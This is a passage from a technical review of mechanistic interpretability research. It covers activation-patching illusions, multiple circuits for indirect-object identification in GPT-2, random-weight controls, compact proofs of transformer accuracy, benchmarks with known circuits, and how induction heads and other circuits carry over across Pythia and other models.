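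Testing the map on different inputs is another safeguard. Sutter's team trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, and the map scored poorly on sentences with other names, apparently because it had learned how to handle particular names. Held-out sentences with names from the training set did not reveal the problem, so the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in whatever feature the map may rely on.

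### A direction the network doesn't use

Restricting the map to straight directions does not remove every false match. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show why with a network that simply copies its input $x$. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The first unit holds the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is zero for every input. The third carries the input to the output.

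When the network runs on 1, $h = (1, 0, 1)$. Suppose we patch in the value from a run on 5 along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The patch changes the sum of these two units to 5 and keeps their difference at 1, so they become 3 and 2. The third unit stays at 1, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. The patch has this effect because it uses $h_1$, which doesn't affect the output, to activate $h_2$, which is normally zero. A researcher who didn't know this could easily conclude that the direction carries the input to the output.

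The team found signs of the same effect in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that records which name comes first in the indirect-object sentences, and patched it between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. If the patch works, the right name's lead over the other name in the model's predictions should shrink or reverse.

| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name |
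|---|---|
| All activations in one MLP layer | −8% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next matrix ignores | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next matrix ignores | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased the preference, but patching a single direction within it cut the preference by almost half. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that does not affect the output by itself. Patching the direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect without this part. Makelov and colleagues expect such false directions to be common, because the matrix applied to an MLP layer's activations in this model discards at least three quarters of their dimensions.

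Some of the researchers who developed the method for finding such directions disputed the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the same check to $h_3$, a direction in the three-unit network that both sides accept as genuine. After they removed the part that does not affect the output, the patch produced 1.8 instead of 5, so this direction failed the check too.

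The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than one unit. When its length is restored to one, as in Makelov's experiments, the patch produces 5 and $h_3$ passes. But the false direction then produces 5 as well. Without rescaling, the false direction produces 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the genuine direction's 1.8. The objection therefore holds for this small network, where the check can't single out the false direction with or without rescaling. Makelov's team had already noted that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

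Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov's team reply that several components contribute to the answer, so one that shifts the model's preference by half matters even if it rarely reverses the answer.

The two sides mostly agree about what happens when someone patches the direction. Wu's team see it as a discovery about the network's hidden causal structure, which is reasonable if the question is what the network could do. But a claim about a learned algorithm concerns what the network does on ordinary inputs. Makelov's warning still applies to such claims, and if patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole layer, that is a good reason to investigate further.

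### Many circuits for one task

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can look for a second circuit that performs the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. They found the first circuit with an automatic search that set as many connections to zero as possible while preserving accuracy. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing that circuit's connections.

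The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each slightly under 4% of the total, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. On other standard tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model supports each task with several distinct mechanisms, all active during normal operation. They describe the overlap between two circuits as close to chance, but the circuits share 96 connections, while two random sets of the same sizes would share only about 46. The circuits also don't seem independent. When the researchers removed the first one, accuracy fell to 46.2%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

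Repeating the search 20 times supports a shared core. When the search penalized overlap, 11 connections still appeared in all 20 circuits, and these 11 alone produce the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen's team call this overlap negligible because it is a tiny fraction of the connections involved. But if the circuits were unrelated, even one connection common to all 20 would be extraordinarily unlikely.

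The researchers reduced the core further to three connections, which run from the input through the first MLP layer and a single attention head to the output. This chain is right 86.7% of the time. The head receives no information about where to attend, so it gives every word equal weight and can only respond to how often each name occurs. That would be enough to solve the task if the head lowered the logit of every name it attended to, because the repeated name's logit would then fall further. If this is how the chain works, it solves the task quite differently from the 26 heads that Wang's team described.

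Chen and colleagues found accurate circuits without even these three connections, and so argue that the connections are dispensable. But they found those circuits only after splitting the sentences into two groups by word order. The right name always comes first in one group and second in the other, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name is repeated. On the mixed sentences, no search that excluded the three connections produced a circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

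Which circuit a search finds also depends on how strict the test is. With another search method, the lowest overlap between circuits from different runs was 6.4% when the circuits only had to favour the right name, and 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for all possible next words. The stricter test rules out many circuits that pass the easier one, but more than one still passes.

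### Controls with untrained networks

Researchers can also check a method without proposing a rival explanation. They apply it to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and see whether it still finds an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for the number, so some appeared significant by chance.

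The paper describes a similar demonstration with BERT, an older language model, after its weights had been randomised. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in the activations were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive. A standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment with some success, probably because even random weights pass on information about which words a sentence contains. That information is real, but the classifier's success doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

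Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, raise the same concern. They rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned list. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature and score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues that found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study as evidence that description scores can be high even for random structure. A high score therefore does not show that the network learned the feature in training.

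A random network is a useful baseline, because a finding is more convincing if it is much stronger in the trained network. When researchers applied this comparison to classifiers trained on activations, some apparent discoveries disappeared and others shrank considerably. Researchers can also randomise only some of the layers, or use a partly trained network, to learn where and when a feature arises. But these controls can't help them decide between two explanations of behaviour that only the trained network shows. For example, a random network would almost certainly fail at XOR, so the comparison wouldn't rule out either explanation of the four-neuron network.

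### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some of the ambiguity disappears at a coarser level of description. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating a claim up to an equivalence class, meaning a set of explanations that we can't tell apart with the available experiments. Two readings of a neuron that differ only in which state is labeled 1 belong to the same class. The template that covers both Clock and Pizza is one such coarser description, and so is the small core shared by Chen's 20 circuits.

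However, a description of a circuit can be too coarse to distinguish one task from another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks. In Gemma-2 models, one extraction method produced circuits that shared at least 62% of their attention heads and other large components for every pair of tasks. The circuits for Boolean logic and for naming the indirect object were identical at this level. Among neurons, the overlap between tasks was at most 19%, except for one closely related pair. Finding the same large components in two circuits for one task is therefore little evidence that the circuits work alike.

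Simplicity is another criterion for choosing an explanation, but several explanations are often about equally simple. The two formulas for XOR each combine two intermediate results and are about the same length. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their networks either, and they ask whether one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. The simplest circuit can also be misleading, as Chen's three connections may be. Limiting the complexity of the alignment map is easier to justify, because a complicated map can itself perform the computation attributed to the network. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

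Researchers can also give up on uniqueness and judge explanations by how well they help people predict and control a model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours this view, and Méloux and colleagues take it seriously. They point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics without needing to choose between them. The two describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

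This comparison works only for explanations that predict the same result for every intervention someone might want to make, and many of the competing explanations here do not. Suppose an engineer wants the four-neuron network to output 0 on (0, 1) and knows only that it uses OR and AND. That explanation predicts that setting the OR neuron to zero will work, but the network will still output 1 because it also computes XOR in a second way. The engineer may not need a unique explanation to control the network, but does need to know whether another mechanism can produce the same behaviour.

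## Proofs and known answers as stricter tests

A researcher who tests a sample of interventions can miss a second mechanism like the one in the four-neuron XOR network. A mathematical proof about a network reduces this risk, because it has to cover every input and allow for every part of the network, including the parts nobody understands. Researchers can also test their methods by applying them to networks whose algorithms they already know.

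### Explanations as short proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed judging an explanation by the proof it makes possible. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers had one attention head each and no MLP layer, and averaged 99.92% accuracy.

The head attends more to larger numbers and raises the logits of the numbers it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number's size multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 20, 20, 21, 20, the 21 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 20s share the rest.

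You can prove how accurate such a network is without understanding it, by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. A good explanation makes it possible to guarantee high accuracy with far less computation than running every input.

Each proof consists of a calculation $C$ on the network's weights and an argument that, for every network $M$ with this architecture,

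$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M).$$

The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in $C$. Its tightness is $C(M)$ divided by the true accuracy.

Understanding the head shortens the proof. The head outputs a weighted average, so in the input 5, 12, 40, 9, the 5 and 12 together can't distort the output more than the worse of the two would if it filled both positions. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on the simpler inputs 5, 5, 40, 9 and 12, 12, 40, 9, it is also right on the original. They therefore only had to check combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last (where the network produces its answer) and one other.

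Still shorter proofs check only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the rest. Their bounds are weaker partly because of how they combine worst cases. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$. Minimising $f$ and $g$ separately is quicker, but it may use a different $y$ for each, which can't happen in the network. If $g$ depends mainly on $y$, moving its average over $z$ into the first term removes most of the resulting error.

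| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check three numbers at a time | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Check two numbers at a time | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving the average | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The researchers constructed 102 kinds of proof, and the shorter ones generally gave weaker guarantees. Some of this weakness comes from noise, which here means small contributions from the weights that have no apparent structure. The head's attention scores come from a matrix that is almost entirely one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the matrix with that pattern causes little error. But the matrix is a product of several others, and multiplying them out is one of the steps that take a lot of computation. When the researchers simplified each factor separately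 to avoid this step, the error in each factor was small, but the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

As a simplified example, a hundred errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1 if their signs are random, but to 1 if they all have the same sign. A proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless someone can show why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for the cancellation, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of the typical case.

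A loose guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right about everything that can be explained. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that tightness reflects how good the explanation is. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern. But even for the type with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for only 41% of the variation in tightness.

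### An integral inside the MLP layer

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP layer, the part of the modular-addition networks that was hardest to explain. In December 2024, Yip and colleagues, who had all worked on the compact proofs, pointed out that earlier teams had established what this layer does by running it on every pair of numbers. As a proof, this table of outputs is no shorter than a brute-force check.

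They studied a network that adds modulo 59 with constant attention, the architecture for which Zhong and colleagues had proposed the Pizza algorithm. Most of its 512 neurons respond mainly to one of four key frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22. With $w_k = 2\pi k/59$, a neuron with frequency $k$ and phase $\phi_i$ receives approximately

$$\cos\!\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\,\cos\!\big(w_k(a+b)/2+\phi_i\big).$$

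Neuron $i$ sets negative values to zero and adds a multiple of $\cos(w_k c+\psi_i)$ to the logit of each candidate answer $c$. Yip and colleagues found that the output phase $\psi_i$ is almost exactly twice the input phase $\phi_i$.

The factor containing $a-b$ is the same for every neuron in the group, so it can wait. If there were a neuron for every possible phase, adding up their outputs would amount to computing an integral:

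$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos(w_k(a+b)/2+\phi)\big]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. To see why, let $\theta = \phi + w_k(a+b)/2$. The first cosine becomes $\cos\theta$, which is positive only between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. The second becomes $\cos(2\theta - w_k(a+b-c))$. Expanding it gives a sine term that cancels over this range and leaves

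$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos 2\theta\,d\theta = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The doubled phase is essential because the neurons receive only half the angle for $a+b$, and doubling the phase at the output restores the full angle.

The real layer has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the area under the curve with rectangles, one per neuron. A neuron's phase sets its rectangle's position and height, and its weights set the width. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049, so the phases are spaced hardly more evenly than if they were random. The rectangles' total area is still within 3% to 5% of the integral.

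Those percentages come from running every input. To get a guarantee without doing so, Yip and colleagues split the activation function into two parts, $\text{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$. The contribution of $x/2$ to the integral is zero, and because it is linear, a small table is enough to describe what it does in the real network. For $|x|/2$, they used the fact that the curve's slope is never more than 2. At a distance $d$ from a neuron's phase, the curve can therefore differ from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most $2d$, and the total error is at most

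$$2\sum_i \int_{\text{rectangle } i} |\phi-\phi_i|\,d\phi.$$

Since $a$, $b$ and $c$ do not appear, a single pass through the neurons covers all inputs, and the time it takes grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. The researchers then added an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double. The figures below are relative to the average size of the integral, so a bound of 1 would be no better than assuming the layer always outputs zero.

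| Key frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The guaranteed errors are more than ten times the actual ones, for much the same reason as before. Where the rectangles are crowded in one region and sparse in the next, the errors partly cancel, but the researchers had no way to include this in the bound without a lot of computation. The guarantee also looks weaker when they apply it to the whole activation function instead of the $|x|/2$ part. At frequency 12, the best bound is then 0.55, while assuming an output of zero gives an error of only 0.42. And because the bound leaves out some smaller terms, such as the paths around the MLP layer, it does not guarantee that any particular answer is right. The doubled phases and the small measured errors are stronger evidence for the integral than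 the proof is.

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, each neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions. For 82% of the 358 key frequencies in those 100 networks, the measured errors were all below 0.1. The integral therefore describes most networks of this kind.

### How the network repairs the Pizza algorithm

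The factor set aside earlier, $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$, makes the Pizza algorithm weak when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on the circle. Yet the network gets every sum right, and the Clock formula, which lacks this factor, explained 98% of the variance in its logits, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. When Yip and colleagues looked only at the contribution from the $|x|/2$ part of the neurons, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%.

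The difference comes from a smaller wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, with a phase of about $2\phi_i + \pi$. Integrating its contribution in the same way gives

$$-\tfrac{\pi}{2}\cos(w_k(a-b))\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

This term is strongest where the main term fails. For two numbers 29 apart at frequency 1, the Pizza factor is close to zero, but $-\cos(w_k(a-b))$ is 0.999, so the smaller wave contributes to the right answer at almost full strength. About 84% of neurons in the networks examined had this doubled frequency as their second strongest.

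A researcher who fitted only the logits would have classified this network as a Clock, even though its constant attention can't multiply waves, which the Clock algorithm requires.

### Networks built to order

A proof tests an existing explanation. To test a method for discovering explanations, researchers need a network whose algorithm they already know. The compiler Tracr produces such networks from programs written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to the operations of attention heads and MLP layers. *Tracr* (2023) presents these compiled models as a way to calibrate interpretability methods, but notes that they are much less realistic than trained ones.

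In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) describe how much compiled models differ from trained ones. Most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, each feature has its own space, and the task uses only a small part of the network. These properties may be one reason that only compiled circuits passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests.

Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary-looking transformers to carry out known programs. During training, they swapped activations between inputs (interchange interventions) and penalised the network when its output differed from the program's output under the corresponding swap. Parts outside the intended circuit still influenced the answers, so they also swapped activations in those parts and penalised any change in the output. They released 86 such models, 85 based on RASP programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object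 circuit.

The weights in these models are distributed much more like those of normally trained networks than Tracr's are. But the answer is a little less certain than in a compiled model. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components with their averages, only those in the intended circuit mattered, but when they set components to zero (zero ablation), some outside it mattered too. They grant that this may mean the circuits "are not entirely true", although they regard zero ablation as unreliable.

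On 16 of the models, they compared five methods for finding circuits. The method that tests connections by patching them did best, though it was not statistically distinguishable from a method based on gradients (measures of how the output responds to tiny changes). The patching method clearly beat one that learns which components can be switched off. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, could not show whether the patching method was better than that one.

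A method that fails on such small models might still work on the largest ones, although Gupta and colleagues argue that it will not. They noticed that gradients in their models were unusually small, perhaps because of the special training, and this could hurt the performance of a method that works well on normal networks.

### Scoring methods without a known answer

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark extends such comparisons to language models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, chose four tasks, including arithmetic and school science questions, and models up to Llama 3.1 8B. Only one of their models, trained in the InterpBench way on the indirect-object task, has a known circuit. For the others they measured faithfulness. If $f(C_k)$ is the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit with a fraction $k$ of the connections recovers, the score is

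$$\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

which they estimate from ten circuit sizes. A perfect score is 0. For the model with a known circuit, they report how often a method ranks a true connection above a false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing gives on average.

| Method | Finds the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
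| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Gradient estimate, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Comparing vectors, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Patching each connection gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than a random ranking at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, which may partly explain the poor result, and one model is too few to rank methods. Still, the results suggest that a good faithfulness score doesn't show that a method has found the true circuit.

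Mueller and colleagues also tested whether methods can locate an intermediate value. For 17 + 25, a model that carries the one should answer 42. If researchers copy the activations that hold the carry into this run from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the answer should become 32. The best method matched such predictions in at most 65% of cases in Llama, and no method did better than chance in Gemma-2 2B. On multiple-choice questions, a trained linear alignment map found where Llama represents the position of the right option with up to 91% accuracy. Features from sparse autoencoders generally did no better than plain neurons.

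Mueller and colleagues could not tell whether the models have no carry or represent it in a way their methods can't detect. They could have looked up the answer in a network whose algorithm was known.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports some progress from a competition based on the benchmark later that year. Entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects. Methods with non-linear components were substantially better at locating intermediate values. Sutter and colleagues had used non-linear maps to match an algorithm to random networks, so such a gain is convincing only if it disappears when the network's weights are random.

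### From weights back to a program

Tracr turns a program into weights, and researchers have also tried the reverse, recovering a program from weights. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) attempted this for compiled models. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, did this for small transformers that had learned their tasks through normal training.

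They first translate the whole network into their own version of RASP. Each route that information can take through the network becomes a separate variable, which records, for instance, the tokens or positions a head has gathered. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace the network's rescaling steps. But the program is useless to a reader because its size grows exponentially with the number of layers.

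Huang and colleagues then remove every part that hardly affects the output and try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple instructions, such as "attend to positions holding the same token". They count the result as faithful if the program and the network make the same predictions on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the two agree at every position where the network was scored during training.

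One of the recovered programs finds the most common symbol in a sequence by building a histogram. A head that attends equally to every symbol in "aabab" outputs 60% a and 40% b, and the program picks the larger. Other programs copy a sequence by looking up what followed the same symbol earlier, or check brackets by counting them. Unlike a circuit found on one sentence template, these programs apply to inputs of any length the network accepts.

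The method often worked on networks that handled sequences longer than those in training, but failed on networks that did not. Huang and colleagues suggest that the networks it failed on rely on more tangled mechanisms, which fits a theory that transformers handle longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task. However, the linear replacement for rescaling also tended to work only in networks that handled longer inputs, so the method's limits may partly explain the failures. Because the threshold is 90%, even a successful program can be wrong about one input in ten.

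### What stands in the way for language models

The computation or labour required is an obstacle for all of these approaches. Gross and colleagues could feasibly run the brute-force proof only for inputs of up to four numbers, and the errors that loosen shorter proofs can grow with every added layer. Yip and colleagues say their own approach is highly labour-intensive and needs automated tools to be practical. Patching every connection was too slow for the larger models in Mueller's benchmark. Huang and colleagues avoid writing out their full program by expanding and pruning it in stages, but they have shown this only for small models of an older design.

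A proof of accuracy also needs a formal specification, a precise rule for which outputs are right. This rule takes one line if the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody can write one for a helpful answer to a medical question. Researchers can avoid this problem by proving instead that a circuit agrees with the full model, whether or not the model is right.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that circuits in image classifiers give outputs close to the full network's for every possible image within a small distance of each chosen image. They joined the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, then checked it with existing verification software. Circuits found by testing a sample of inputs lacked this guarantee, and tiny changes to an image could make them disagree with the model.

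The same approach can guarantee different kinds of minimality. Suppose three components output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the circuit combines them with XOR. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the result is $x_2$. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, so each looks necessary, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a smaller circuit that works. Hadad and colleagues' algorithms rule out such cases to varying degrees, and stronger guarantees require more computation. Their proofs establish which components are enough for inputs near the chosen images, but don't identify the algorithm those components carry out. The researchers tested only vision models.

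The lack of a known answer may be the hardest obstacle to remove. *Tracr* concedes that researchers "will likely never compile fully featured language models". InterpBench-style training also requires someone to write the algorithm first, and nobody has written one for most of what a language model does. Gupta and colleagues propose building models that contain many known circuits at once, which would at least test whether a method can find one algorithm among others.

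## Whether a circuit found in one language model holds in others

Reverse-engineering one behaviour of one language model takes so much work that researchers hope to reuse the results. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, uses to name the indirect object of a sentence. If newer models do the task in the same way, that analysis is a guide to all of them. Otherwise, researchers have to repeat the work for each new model.

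### What counts as the same circuit

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for when a finding about one model should hold in another. Part of the difficulty is deciding what would count as the same circuit. Researchers identify heads by number, such as layer 4, head 6, but the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A layer simply adds up its heads' outputs, so shuffling the heads would change nothing. Trott proposes five axes along which components of two models might correspond:

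| Axis | What the two components share |
|---|---|
| Function | They do the same job |
| Position | They are in the same layer, or the same fraction of the way through the model |
| Development | They appear at the same point in training |
| Relation | They interact with the same kinds of component |
| Configuration | Their weights occupy the same region of weight space |

Trott thinks only a shared function is strictly necessary. The other axes let researchers say, for instance, that two models acquire heads with the same function at different times.

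He tested development and position on a very simple component, an attention head that looks one token back. His models came from Pythia, a family of language models published with snapshots from throughout their training. He used nine versions each of the models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The versions of a given size differed in their random seed, which determines the starting weights. At 16 points in training, he ran all 36 networks on ten English stories and measured how much attention each head gave to the preceding token. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, a head's score is

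$$R = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} a_{i,i-1},$$

where $a_{i,i-1}$ is the proportion of attention that the head gives to position $i-1$ when it is at position $i$.

In models of every size, the highest-scoring heads emerged at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of text. A single curve that depended only on the training step fitted all 36 networks with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The higher peak is partly expected, because Trott recorded only the best head in each network, and larger networks have more heads.

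The heads' position varied more. In the smallest model, the best head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, the heads' positions had little in common beyond a weak tendency towards the middle layers.

Trott measured attention patterns but did no ablations, so the results don't show whether these heads affect the networks' predictions, or whether they do so in the same way across networks. All the networks also learned from the same data, so the shared timing may come more from the data than from transformers in general.

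### Induction heads

The induction circuit is the best candidate for a circuit that appears in nearly every language model. It combines heads that look one token back with induction heads, which continue patterns that have occurred before. If a text contains "Tamsin Yeo" and later "Tamsin" again, an induction head raises the logit for "Yeo".

Leaving out a scaling factor, a head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is

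$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top \,\Omega\, x_j,$$

where $\Omega$ is a matrix of weights and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual streams at the two positions. If each name is one token, the circuit works as follows:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Yeo" attends to "Tamsin" and adds information about it to the residual stream. The stream at "Yeo" now records which token came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head is at the second "Tamsin". Its matrix $\Omega$ gives a high score to any position whose recorded previous token matches the current one, so it attends to "Yeo".
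3. The head copies "Yeo" to the output.

One layer is not enough, because the residual stream at "Yeo" contains nothing about "Tamsin" until a head has moved that information there, so no attention score in the first layer can depend on it.

Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads in 2021 in two-layer transformers without MLP layers, and researchers have since found them in much larger models. In Pythia, they appear after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens regardless of the model's size. In Wang's indirect-object circuit, they help signal which name is repeated. Trott suggests they transfer well because their function is so closely tied to predicting the next token from the previous ones, which every language model learns to do.

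Some of the evidence from newer models is causal. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how induction heads in Qwen2.5 models work with "context matching" heads, which encode the hidden context that generated a sequence. The paper also reports a subset of the experiments on Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, all of which had both kinds of head. Ablations, with random heads as a control, showed that the models' ability to learn the sequences depended on the context-matching heads.

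A head can have the right attention pattern without being useful. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested models on random tokens in which one pair occurred earlier in the sequence. The best head in Pythia-160M scored 0.67 for attending to the right place, but the model predicted the next token much worse than chance, and ablating up to 20 heads caused no meaningful damage. In ordinary sentences, though, the same model seems to use induction heads to find the indirect object.

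### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads are the main mechanism behind this ability. In small models, the heads appeared during training just as in-context learning improved, and removing them made in-context learning worse.

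"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning, apparently because the damaged model was worse at ordinary prediction, which left more tokens for in-context learning to improve.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used a different measure. They gave models ten examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and checked whether the next answer was right. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples demonstrate. To find these, they averaged a head's output $a$ over normal prompts for a task to get $\bar{a}$. They then inserted $\bar{a}$ into a run on a prompt $\tilde{p}$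 whose example answers were shuffled. The head's score is the resulting increase in the model's output for the right answer $y$:

$$f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y].$$

The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score shared no heads. However, function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% of all heads. Earlier researchers who ablated induction heads may therefore have removed some function-vector heads too.

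Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy by about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it considerably. Induction heads mattered more on the older measure in all but the smallest models, although the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "in-context learning" means.

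The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their causal effect on tasks of this kind but selected induction heads for their attention on random tokens. They reduced this bias by testing on tasks they had not used for selection. In their smallest model, the two types of head had similar effects, so even a type that every model has can matter less in a large model than in a small one.

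Induction heads and function-vector heads may also be related. In Pythia, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still harms performance, which is some evidence against the alternative explanation that the same heads do both jobs.

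### The same algorithm on different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed whole circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It covered four simple tasks, including naming the indirect object. At each training snapshot, the researchers used an automatic search to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

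The types of head these tasks need appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Name movers, for example, emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens. The researchers suggest that models may learn common tasks first. This would explain the similar timing, because all Pythia models see the same data.

Individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the model's main successor head, which turns "Thursday" into "Friday" or "11" into "12", lost that function, and a head six layers later took it over. Performance stayed roughly the same throughout.

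To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues checked three steps of the indirect-object circuit in the models that could do the task. For each step they calculated

$$\frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected heads}}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that could act at this step}}.$$

The result was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. It changed little after the circuit formed, so the researchers concluded that the algorithm was stable.

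This is good evidence that the original steps continued to matter, but weaker evidence that they were the whole algorithm. At each snapshot, the researchers chose heads that passed tests for the expected functions. This method can confirm a known algorithm but can't describe another one operating alongside it, and the percentages don't rule out a second algorithm.

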